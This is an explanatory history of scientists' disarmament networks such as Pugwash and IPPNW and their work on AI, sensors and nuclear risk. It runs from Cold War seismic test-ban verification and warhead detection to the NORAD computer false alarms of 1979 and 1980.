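# Scientists' disarmament networks and their work on AI, sensors and nuclear risk

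## What the networks are and why AI and sensors matter to nuclear risk

On 4 December 2026, the states that have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) ended their first review conference in New York by calling on every nuclear-armed country to keep its weapons under human control. They warned that artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies in nuclear command and warning systems could raise the danger, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

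Since the 1950s, scientists from rival countries have met to work out how new technology changes the risk of nuclear war, and have taken their conclusions to governments. The best known of their organisations, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, traces its origin to a 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. Physicians formed a counterpart in 1980, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), and since 2023 the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) has had its own scientific advisers. This work repeatedly deals with sensors and with computing, which now largely means AI.

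A scientists' network can speak at a conference without being the source of a given sentence in its declaration, so its influence has to be judged case by case. The neurologist Kati Juva, co-president of IPPNW, addressed the conference the day before the declaration. In the text that IPPNW (2026) published, Juva described burns, radiation sickness and famine, and asked the treaty's members to renew their scientific advisers' mandate, but did not mention AI.

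### Hidden weapons and trusted warning

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making the attacker expect unbearable retaliation. The threat depends on the weapons that would survive an attack, so strategists care less about how many weapons a state owns than about its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A counterforce strike targets the other side's nuclear weapons and command systems rather than its cities. If a government believes such a strike would leave its rival with almost nothing to fire back, it may be tempted to strike in a crisis. If the rival anticipates this, it may be tempted to fire before it loses its weapons.

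A state can protect its missiles in concrete silos, but silos don't move and satellites can photograph them. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles depend on the enemy not knowing where they are. Suppose a state has 40 mobile launchers, an attacker can locate a fraction *f* of them at the moment of attack, and it destroys each launcher it has located with probability *k*. On average, 40 × (1 − *fk*) launchers survive. If *f* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.9, that is 22 launchers. If *f* rises to 0.95 and *k* stays the same, about six survive. These figures are invented, but they show that better sensors can weaken a deterrent even if the attacker's missiles don't improve. Six surviving launchers might still deter an attack, though. The attacker would also need to know where nearly all 40 were at the same moment, which is much harder than finding each of them occasionally.

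A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack can also fire them before the enemy's warheads land, which is called launch on warning. American officials tend to speak of "launch under attack" when several independent sensors have confirmed the attack. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that this name is misleading, because the missiles would still leave before any enemy warhead had gone off. A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and detecting it, checking the warning and sending orders take up much of that time. Neighbouring countries have far less time. When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister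 later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so a state that plans to launch on warning has to trust its warning system. The system can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative), and tuning it to reduce one error usually increases the other. Because real attacks are so rare, even a very good system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a system detects 99 attacks in 100 and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, then over a million days the system will give about 100 false alarms and, on average, one true one, so an alarm has roughly a 1 per cent chance of being real. Officers who understand this check whether a second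 sensor agrees and whether anybody has a reason to attack that day. Both checks take time. In a grave crisis an attack is more likely, so the same alarm deserves more belief, but a mistake would also be easiest to make then.

Two worries run through the scientists' work. One is that sensors, with software to search their data, might find the submarines and mobile missiles on which retaliation depends. The other is that computers might misreport an attack, or rush the people who have to judge whether a report is true. Twenty specialists raised both at a Pugwash meeting in July 2026. Pugwash's summary, *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), includes AI-enabled surveillance that threatens the survivability of nuclear forces and AI that shortens the time for a decision. The summary covers a range of views and is not a consensus statement.

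The two worries reinforce each other. A state that fears for its hidden weapons may build more of them or move them more often. Su and colleagues argue that it may also adopt launch on warning, in which case more depends on its warning computers. Opponents can also use AI. Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to Pugwash's plenary meeting, listed interference with command systems and disinformation aimed at decision-makers among the subjects that need research.

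Sources disagree about whether AI would leave leaders with less time. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum before the TPNW conference thought it could. Su and colleagues describe how software that sorts data faster might instead detect an attack earlier and give leaders longer to respond. The participants in Rome accepted that AI may process information faster but doubted the benefit, since people would have to spend the time gained checking its output. Much depends on whether commanders keep the time saved for deliberation or lose it by planning for a faster response because one has become possible.

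IPPNW wants to eliminate nuclear weapons, and the TPNW's members say it is imperative to end reliance on them, yet scientists who share that aim worry about whether the weapons can survive an attack. The usual way to reconcile these positions is through strategic stability, which Su and colleagues define as the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. Someone who thinks deterrence is a bad long-term arrangement can still prefer that, while it lasts, nobody feels pressure to strike first.

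### Which AI and which sensors

Most of the computers in question belong to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, computers, links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide what to do and send orders to its forces. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to the software of command-and-control systems, while the American definition covers a whole infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces. The scope of a government's promise to keep AI out of NC3, or to keep people in it, therefore depends on how that government defines the term.

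"AI" is looser still. States have no agreed definition, the UN Secretary-General observes in the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025), a report that describes it broadly as systems that learn, predict, decide and do other tasks thought to need something like human intelligence. Four uses matter here:

- Image recognition picks out objects in pictures, for instance a missile launcher under trees in one satellite photograph out of many thousands.
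- Data fusion combines reports from different sensors into one estimate of what is where. It can make a weak signal useful, and it can also bury the error of a single bad sensor inside a confident-looking result.
- Language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text from patterns in very large collections of writing. A staff officer might use one to summarise intelligence or to draft options.
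- Decision support is any software that sets out assessments or recommended actions for a commander. It may contain all of the above, or only old-fashioned rules.

A good deal of the scientists' concern is with decision support, where a person still signs off, rather than with the popular fear of a machine that gives the order to fire. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias. The Rome participants held that a person "in the loop" is not enough if the software has already chosen which facts and options that person sees. Training data is also scarce. Image recognition can learn from millions of labelled pictures, but the world has had only a handful of nuclear crises. Su and colleagues say that this shortage pushes developers towards language models, which need no special archive of crises. The shortage remains, however, because even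 a model trained on every history of the Cuban missile crisis has data on only one crisis, which happened to end well.

It is hard to establish from outside how much AI these systems already use. Su and colleagues reported in October 2025 that several nuclear-armed states had explored using AI in early warning, but that nobody had yet directly linked it to the warning networks that China and India are building to make faster launch possible. Some of the argument therefore concerns what states may do, and should carry less weight than evidence of what they have done.

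Satellite cameras photograph bases and roads, but they need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out their own radio pulses, so they work at night and through cloud. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket exhaust and normally give the first notice of a missile launch. Large ground radars then pick up the missile as it rises above their horizon. Light and most radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies hunt submarines chiefly with sonar, either listening for machinery noise or sending out a pulse of sound and listening for the echo. A magnetometer measures the slight disturbance that a submarine's steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, but this fades so fast with distance that an aircraft carrying the instrument must pass almost overhead. Seismometers record ground vibrations, and their main nuclear use is to tell an underground test explosion from an earthquake.

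That last use is part of verification, which means checking that states keep an arms agreement. Sensors can therefore reduce nuclear risk as well as raise it, and the same sensor often does both. A satellite picture that lets an inspector count launchers also shows someone planning a strike where the launchers are. The Rome summary treats this as a reason to doubt that more information always increases stability, particularly when one state collects it without the other's consent.

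### Who does the work

Four kinds of organisation appear in this history, and it helps to keep them apart because they have different claims on a reader's trust.

Pugwash is an international network, run largely by scientists, that aims to reduce or abolish nuclear weapons. In *Science and Security*, Pugwash says it offers policymakers recommendations based on technical analysis. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, campaigns for public and government support for a ban and uses research to that end. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), where Su and colleagues work, is a policy institute whose paid staff publish analysis for officials and the public. It has no membership to mobilise.

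Unlike Pugwash, the TPNW's Scientific Advisory Group was created by governments. It has at most 15 experts, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Treaty members nominate them, and the president of the members' next meeting appoints them. Treaty members ask for the group's papers, whereas Pugwash has to get its work to officials itself.

The four networks are formally separate, but some people belong to more than one. *TPNW Working Groups Advance Treaty Implementation* (Rosa Hernández, 2023), which reported the advisory group's first meeting, named its new co-chairs as Zia Mian, a physicist who directs Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, and Patricia Lewis, who then led the security programme at Chatham House, a London policy institute. Lewis also sits on SIPRI's governing board. Melissa Parke, who heads ICAN, belongs to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network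 (APLN), a policy network. According to APLN (2026), Parke took part that July in an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war, with Pugwash as an organising partner.

Mian also played a part in creating the advisory group. According to Princeton University's *SPIA Researchers Named to Pioneering U.N. Nuclear Treaty Scientific Advisory Group*, he repeated the case for a formal scientific process at the treaty members' first meeting, in 2022, and the states approved the group shortly afterwards. The mandate they adopted came from a working paper by the meeting's president, so at least one diplomat was already persuaded, although the idea may still have come from a scientist.

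Shared funding also links the organisations. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, announced grants to twenty organisations in January 2026. Its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) lists $500,000 each for U.S. Pugwash and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy institute, and $800,000 for an unspecified part of Princeton University. The advisory group's founders wanted an arrangement needing "no or very limited financial resources", in the words of the United Nations (2022) working paper. The members' employers presumably pay for their time, partly with money from foundations and governments.

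Some funders hold views on the question under study. The Future of Life Institute, which presses for limits on AI, paid for a report on AI and nuclear risk by the Federation of American Scientists, as FAS (2026) discloses. The institute had issued its own policy brief on the subject a year earlier. Germany's foreign ministry funded the SIPRI study. This funding doesn't make the findings wrong, but when a network, a campaign, an institute and an advisory group agree, they may not have reached their conclusions independently.

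### Where governments meet

These bodies address most of their writing to three forums. One is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and obliges them to pursue disarmament negotiations. Its other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are outside the treaty. Members review it about every five years, most recently in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 (Open Nuclear Network, 2026). Pugwash (2026) prepared a collection of essays for that review.

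The TPNW goes further and bans developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Countries adopted it in 2017, it took effect in January 2021, and it now has 75 parties. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and all nine boycotted the 2026 review, so the call for human control was addressed to governments that did not attend.

Those nine do have seats in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security. Every UN member can vote there each autumn on draft resolutions, which then go to the full Assembly. The resolutions do not bind states, but they record governments' positions and can commission studies. The Assembly requested the Secretary-General's 2025 report on science and technology, for example.

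None of the three forums is an obvious place to address AI and nuclear risk. The nuclear-armed states are outside the one with the strongest ban, and the only forum that includes them all has no power to bind them. Youth4Disarmament, a UN youth forum, has proposed a working group on the subject and named all three as possible hosts, along with the risk-reduction talks among the five NPT nuclear powers.

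## Sensors in Cold War arms control, 1955 to 1991

### How Pugwash began and how it worked

On 9 July 1955, Bertrand Russell read a statement to reporters in London warning that the hydrogen bomb endangered the whole human race and asking scientists to "assemble in conference" to discuss the danger. Its eleven signatories included Russell and Albert Einstein, who had signed it shortly before his death that April. In July 1957, 22 scientists met in the fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a businessman born there, paid for the meeting. Three or four of the scientists, depending on the account, came from the Soviet Union.

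The organisation that grew out of this meeting had no formal membership. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes a small committee that chose whom to invite, and being invited one year did not guarantee an invitation the next. Participants came as private individuals, circulated their papers beforehand and agreed not to tell outsiders who had said what. From 1961 they also split into working groups by subject. After the meetings, they passed on what they had learned to officials they knew at home.

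Attending Pugwash meetings as a private individual meant different things in Moscow and in London. The leading Soviet participants belonged to their country's scientific elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash from London, was an outsider in British politics and often had to rely on better-connected colleagues. Western governments paid more attention after Pugwash met in Moscow in 1960, and began sending their own advisers. Kraft and Sachse also find that participants never managed to set aside their national loyalties, although Pugwash often said that scientists could. A Soviet physicist's suggestion might therefore be a personal idea, or one that the government wanted to try out without committing itself. This ambiguity made the meetings useful to diplomats, but makes it harder to establish who influenced whom.

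### Telling a small explosion from an earthquake

By 1958 the American and Soviet governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. An explosion in the air can be detected by its sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, but a deep underground explosion may produce only ground vibrations. About ten earthquakes a day produce vibrations as strong as those from a small nuclear test, so detecting an underground test was easier than proving that it was not an earthquake.

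Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. The delegations to this Conference of Experts represented governments, not Pugwash, although both East and West sent scientists. They had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT).

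The delegates relied on "first motion", the direction in which the ground first moves, to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. But background noise often hides the start of the wave. The Western delegates also pointed out that anyone could reverse a seismograph's trace by switching a few wires, so they would not rely on stations that the suspected country staffed.

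Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe the competing designs for a monitoring network. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650. The delegates settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, which would identify 90 per cent of events at five kilotons. Between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year could still be mistaken for explosions of that size. The conference did not agree on who would decide whether to send inspectors.

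The agreement soon came apart. American underground tests that October produced weaker signals than the experts had expected, and in late 1959 the two sides met again to argue over the data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, shows how closely scientific opinion followed nationality. No Soviet scientist defended the American seismograph and no American criticised it. The main quarrel was over how to turn an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, into a seismic magnitude *M*:

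- The American fit was *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*.
- The Soviet fit was *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

The logarithm of one is zero, so for a one-kiloton test the American formula gave a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gave 4.2. At 19 kilotons the two differed by only about 0.1. The gap mattered a great deal for small tests because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, while the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000.

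Much of the difference came from which readings each side counted. At distances of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres, a layer in the Earth's upper mantle spreads the waves out and weakens them. The Soviet scientists left out readings from this "shadow zone" and nearby distances as unreliable, which raised the average magnitude. The Americans kept them and accused the Soviets of discarding inconvenient data.

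Later measurements supported neither side completely. The formula seismologists had adopted for Nevada by 1981 gives a one-kiloton test a magnitude of 3.92, about midway between the American and Soviet estimates. The figure is 4.45 for the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, higher than even the Soviet delegation had claimed, because rock there transmits seismic waves better. The comparison is rough, since seismologists in 1959 used several magnitude scales, but it suggests that the Americans had greatly underestimated how easy a Soviet test would be to detect.

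Another worry was that a country could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The physicist Albert Latter calculated that this could shake the surrounding rock up to 300 times less. An American government panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction more likely. Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, presented the theory alongside Latter, so the dispute did not simply follow the scientists' views on disarmament. Richards and Zavales judge that later experience showed hiding a test this way to be much less practical than people feared in 1963.

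Seismologists learned to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes too late to help the negotiators. When an explosion and an earthquake send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the explosion's surface waves are only about a sixth as large. Comparing the two types of wave distinguishes most explosions from shallow earthquakes. Seismologists can rule out many other events as explosions by their location or depth, since nobody can drill a test shaft 30 kilometres deep. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists put the number at about zero.

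### Sealed boxes and a shared network

In 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes". The stations would record inside the Soviet Union without a resident foreign crew, and the seal would guard against tampering. Soviet diplomats proposed automatic stations at the Geneva disarmament talks that November. They later named three sites and agreed that foreigners could help install the stations.

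The Soviet Union wanted the boxes to replace inspections, but the United States wanted both. President Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections a year, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three. The United States thought it might manage with seven boxes, but the Soviet side would accept only three. The private talks ended in January 1963. That summer the two governments and Britain agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground. The treaty did not provide for monitoring stations. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades.

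Seismologists kept working on a monitoring system through another channel. On 22 July 1976 the negotiating body in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. The group was still meeting ten years later under Ola Dahlman of Sweden, according to a progress report of the Conference on Disarmament (1986). Governments set it up, as the TPNW's members later set up their own group. A Dutch ambassador told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament that the group's design had three parts: seismic observatories, the communications system of the World Meteorological Organization, and international data centres.

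The Group tested the design in 1984. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* describes how 37 countries sent reports to centres in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm, which located each event and sent lists back. The reports were mostly short measurements, such as the time and strength of a signal. By 1988 the Conference on Disarmament had approved a second trial, and the Group was planning for countries to exchange the recordings themselves, so that analysts elsewhere could check a station's reading. Each government would still make the final decision on whether an event was an explosion.

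None of this produced a treaty at the time, but negotiators had a tested design when talks on a full ban opened in 1994. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not entered into force, provides for 170 seismic stations that report to an international data centre.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, five months after becoming leader, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused and suggested that the Soviets were cheating. That October Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, met the American physicist Frank von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen. Von Hippel recalls in his memoir, *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), that Velikhov proposed asking a credible outside group to check.

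The outside group was the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation. Its physicist Thomas Cochran had been developing a similar plan and presented it at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall that Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend and then signed an agreement with the NRDC. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada two years later.

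The team chose instruments that record faster vibrations than earthquake researchers normally studied, and put the permanent ones in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. Recording faster vibrations could help detect small tests. In September 1979, a Norwegian seismic array had already picked up a half-kiloton Soviet test as a sharp spike at 3.2 to 5.2 cycles per second, while a distant earthquake dominated the recording at lower frequencies. The seismologists also set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the local rock carried the waves.

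The stations let outsiders check Gorbachev's moratorium from inside the country, which earlier Soviet leaders had resisted. That August the US House of Representatives passed a measure to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who worked on it, says in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that even campaigners for a test ban had thought it had no chance. The monitoring agreement was reached between that prediction and the vote. The Senate did not support a halt until six years later, and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

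### A warhead in the Black Sea

The Soviet government wanted arms agreements to cover American nuclear cruise missiles at sea. American negotiators refused, partly on the grounds that inspectors could not tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one without intruding too far. On 5 July 1989 Velikhov and the NRDC tested this claim on the cruiser *Slava*, which the Soviet navy lent them for a day with a single nuclear-armed missile in one of its launch tubes.

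The American team put a germanium detector on the tube. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies, which the detector could measure precisely enough to identify the isotope. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, found uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. They estimated that the same equipment could probably have identified both from four metres away. The readings did not reveal details of the warhead's design, which mattered because neither navy would have accepted inspections that gave away its secrets.

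A Soviet helicopter made the longer-range measurement. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (2009), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, describe its neutron detector, part of a system called Sovietnik. The helicopter circled the ship at 30 to 80 metres, according to Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026), and von Hippel and colleagues say it detected the warhead from up to 70 metres. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so a detector at 70 metres receives about one three-hundredth of what it would at four metres, even before the air absorbs any. The system worked because the sea and air give off few neutrons. It could reveal that something unusual was aboard but could not identify the material as precisely as a germanium detector could.

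Detection was easier on the *Slava* because the launcher sat above the deck with no shielding and everyone knew which tube held the warhead. An inspector would more often have to establish that no warhead was present, perhaps on a ship whose crew had tried to hide one. *Detecting nuclear warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), a joint American and Soviet study, estimated that detectors could find ordinary unshielded weapons from tens of metres away. For shielded weapons, it proposed high-energy X-rays, which would show either the warhead's dense core or the shielding around it. Such an inspection would be far more intrusive than flying a helicopter past the ship.

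The experiment weakened the argument that checking was impossible, but governments did not adopt its methods for ships. The START arms treaty of July 1991 left sea-launched cruise missiles to separate declarations, with no inspections aboard ships. Soviet physicists later disclosed that their helicopter verification system had also been used for spy flights over American ships carrying nuclear weapons.

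### Whether submarines could still hide

Scientists had begun to worry about better sensors at sea well before this. In November 1972 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and the Carnegie Endowment held a symposium in Wisconsin, and Tsipis, Cahn and Feld (1973) edited the resulting book, *The Future of the sea-based deterrent*. The symposium was not a Pugwash meeting, but Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became secretary-general of Pugwash in 1973. The symposium examined the growing belief that advances in anti-submarine warfare could threaten missile submarines and therefore the ability to retaliate. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of the Submarine-based Deterrent*, such a threat might cause the arms limits that the superpowers had agreed in 1972 to give way to a new arms race.

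According to a SIPRI analysis, the vulnerability of submarines had become an urgent question because more accurate missiles were putting land-based missiles at risk. Stability therefore depended increasingly on submarines, just as anti-submarine forces were improving. Navies had traditionally used those forces to protect shipping, which they could do by sinking submarines one at a time over months. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find nearly all of the submarines at once, as with mobile launchers on land.

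Gradual losses of missile submarines could also be dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Attacking the Soviet Sea Based Deterrent* (1986) examined a US Navy strategy of attacking Soviet missile submarines with conventional weapons early in a conventional war. The Navy hoped to tie down the Soviet attack submarines needed to defend them. But a Soviet leader watching the deterrent shrink could not be sure that this was all the Navy intended. Sensors could help create that pressure even if they could not find every submarine. This matters again now that researchers are asking whether AI could make submarines easier to find.

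### How to tell whether the scientists mattered

Pugwash makes fairly modest claims for itself. Its history on the Nobel Prize website, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, says the meetings played a useful background role in preparing the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several later agreements. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes a 1972 Soviet memorandum that lists six treaties its author thought had come out of Pugwash proposals. The memorandum came from a Soviet participant's papers and was addressed to the leadership of the Soviet Academy, so it is valuable evidence of what insiders believed but hardly impartial.

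Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, uses the term "epistemic communities" for networks of experts who help governments understand a complicated problem and work out what they want. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applies the idea to nuclear arms control. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories about how one might start and how to prevent it. Adler argues that a loose American community of experts supplied many of these theories. In his account, scientists could have considerable influence even though politicians chose among the theories. The chosen ideas then spread to other governments, including the Soviet one.

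In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista looked at the Soviet side and argued that Pugwash, the physicians of IPPNW and similar groups had helped change Moscow's policies. Many observers have thought these groups' influence negligible and credited the Reagan administration with ending the Cold War. The documents may never settle the matter. Notes from a 1994 interview, Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, record that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope.

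Four questions make a claim of influence easier to check:

1. Did scientists propose the idea before officials took it up?
2. Is there a documented channel between them?
3. Does the wording or design that governments adopted match the proposal?
4. Would another explanation account for the result just as well?

The Pugwash scientists proposed sealed, unmanned seismic stations, known as black boxes, that might make foreign crews unnecessary. Berkner's panel had recommended unmanned stations in 1959, but only to supplement staffed ones. Richards and Zavales trace the Soviet offer of black boxes to the Pugwash suggestion, and the designs match closely. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also made both governments readier to compromise, so the scientists may have supplied the design for a concession that Moscow already wanted to make. They influenced a Soviet negotiating position, but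 they did not get a ban on underground tests, because the governments could not agree on inspections and Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept a treaty without enough of them. Better seismology might have reduced the number of suspicious events, but a president would still have had to decide how much risk of cheating to accept.

The stations near Semipalatinsk are a better candidate for success. The idea of monitoring inside the Soviet Union was almost thirty years old by then, and several people had revived it at about the same time, so no single scientist can take credit for it. Velikhov and Cochran added a way for private organisations to do it without waiting for a treaty. Velikhov had accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and belonged to what von Hippel (2013) calls Gorbachev's "brain trust", so the scientists' route to Gorbachev is unusually clear. There is also no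 doubt that the stations matched the scientists' proposal, since the scientists built them.

The other explanation is that Gorbachev already wanted to slow an expensive arms race. That accounts well for the moratorium, which began before the agreement with the NRDC. It explains less well why American seismologists were working in Kazakhstan within a year, when the US government had not joined the moratorium. The case that the scientists influenced events is therefore strong for the stations, weaker for the House vote, and weakest for the American halt to testing in 1992, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. In a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko go further and credit it with restarting stalled negotiations. Much of the detailed testimony comes from participants, who may have given their own work too much weight.

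Khrushchev's government was willing to accept three sealed boxes of seismic instruments, while Gorbachev's let American scientists bring in their own equipment. By then seismology had improved, and the scientists had better access to the Soviet leader. Evangelista argues in *The paradox of state strength* that the centralised Soviet system gave outsiders few ways to influence policy, but a leader who took up their ideas could put them into practice. As the system opened up after 1989, the same people had more freedom to argue for their policies but less success in getting them adopted.

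## Computers in nuclear warning, 1979 to 1991

Officers watching for missiles had only minutes to assess a possible attack, while seismologists could argue for months over a single recording. By the late 1970s the officers relied on computers to combine satellite and radar data. In the United States this data went to NORAD, an American and Canadian headquarters under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers sent warnings to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

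Doubtful warnings were common, because other things besides rocket engines look hot from space. In a report to the US Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 occasions in 18 months when duty officers conferred about a detection that might have threatened North America. Four alarms in that period led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior commanders. No alarm had ever reached the last stage, which includes the president.

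One of the four began on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon mistook a spent rocket falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser, got a call about it at four in the morning. The call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents.

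### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, the warning screens falsely showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president aboard.

Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) why the response went no further. Some sensors sent their data directly to the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command as well as to NORAD. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command could see that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. Brown wrote that commanders judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force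 Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

The false warning came from software that simulated an attack, for testing NORAD's new computers, and had passed into the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Newspapers had wrongly reported that someone loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the fault. Brown assured Carter that it could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Within four months, test data had twice entered the system as real. According to memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a new radar's computer mistook a simulated target for a real one on 5 March, and the next day an operator in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, put a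 switch in the wrong position. Officers recognised both errors at once. NORAD then set up a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 had a different cause. At 2:26 a.m. in Washington, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The command's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty officer still ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. After that, a Pentagon screen showed submarine-launched missiles. About 100 B-52 crews started their engines, according to *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987), the fullest of the computer scientists' critiques.

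Hart and Goldwater report that the officers doubted the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers on the screens followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and screens at different command posts showed different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the conference procedures, an airborne command post in the Pacific prepared for take-off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was coming.

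NORAD left its equipment in the same configuration, hoping to catch the fault, and on 6 June the false attack warning came back. Engineers traced it to a 46-cent chip in a machine that passed messages from NORAD to the other command posts. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The messages carried no standard error check, and NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending. NORAD soon added both and changed the test message so that it no longer looked like a warning. Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. It now told him that, in most circumstances, he should first compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors.

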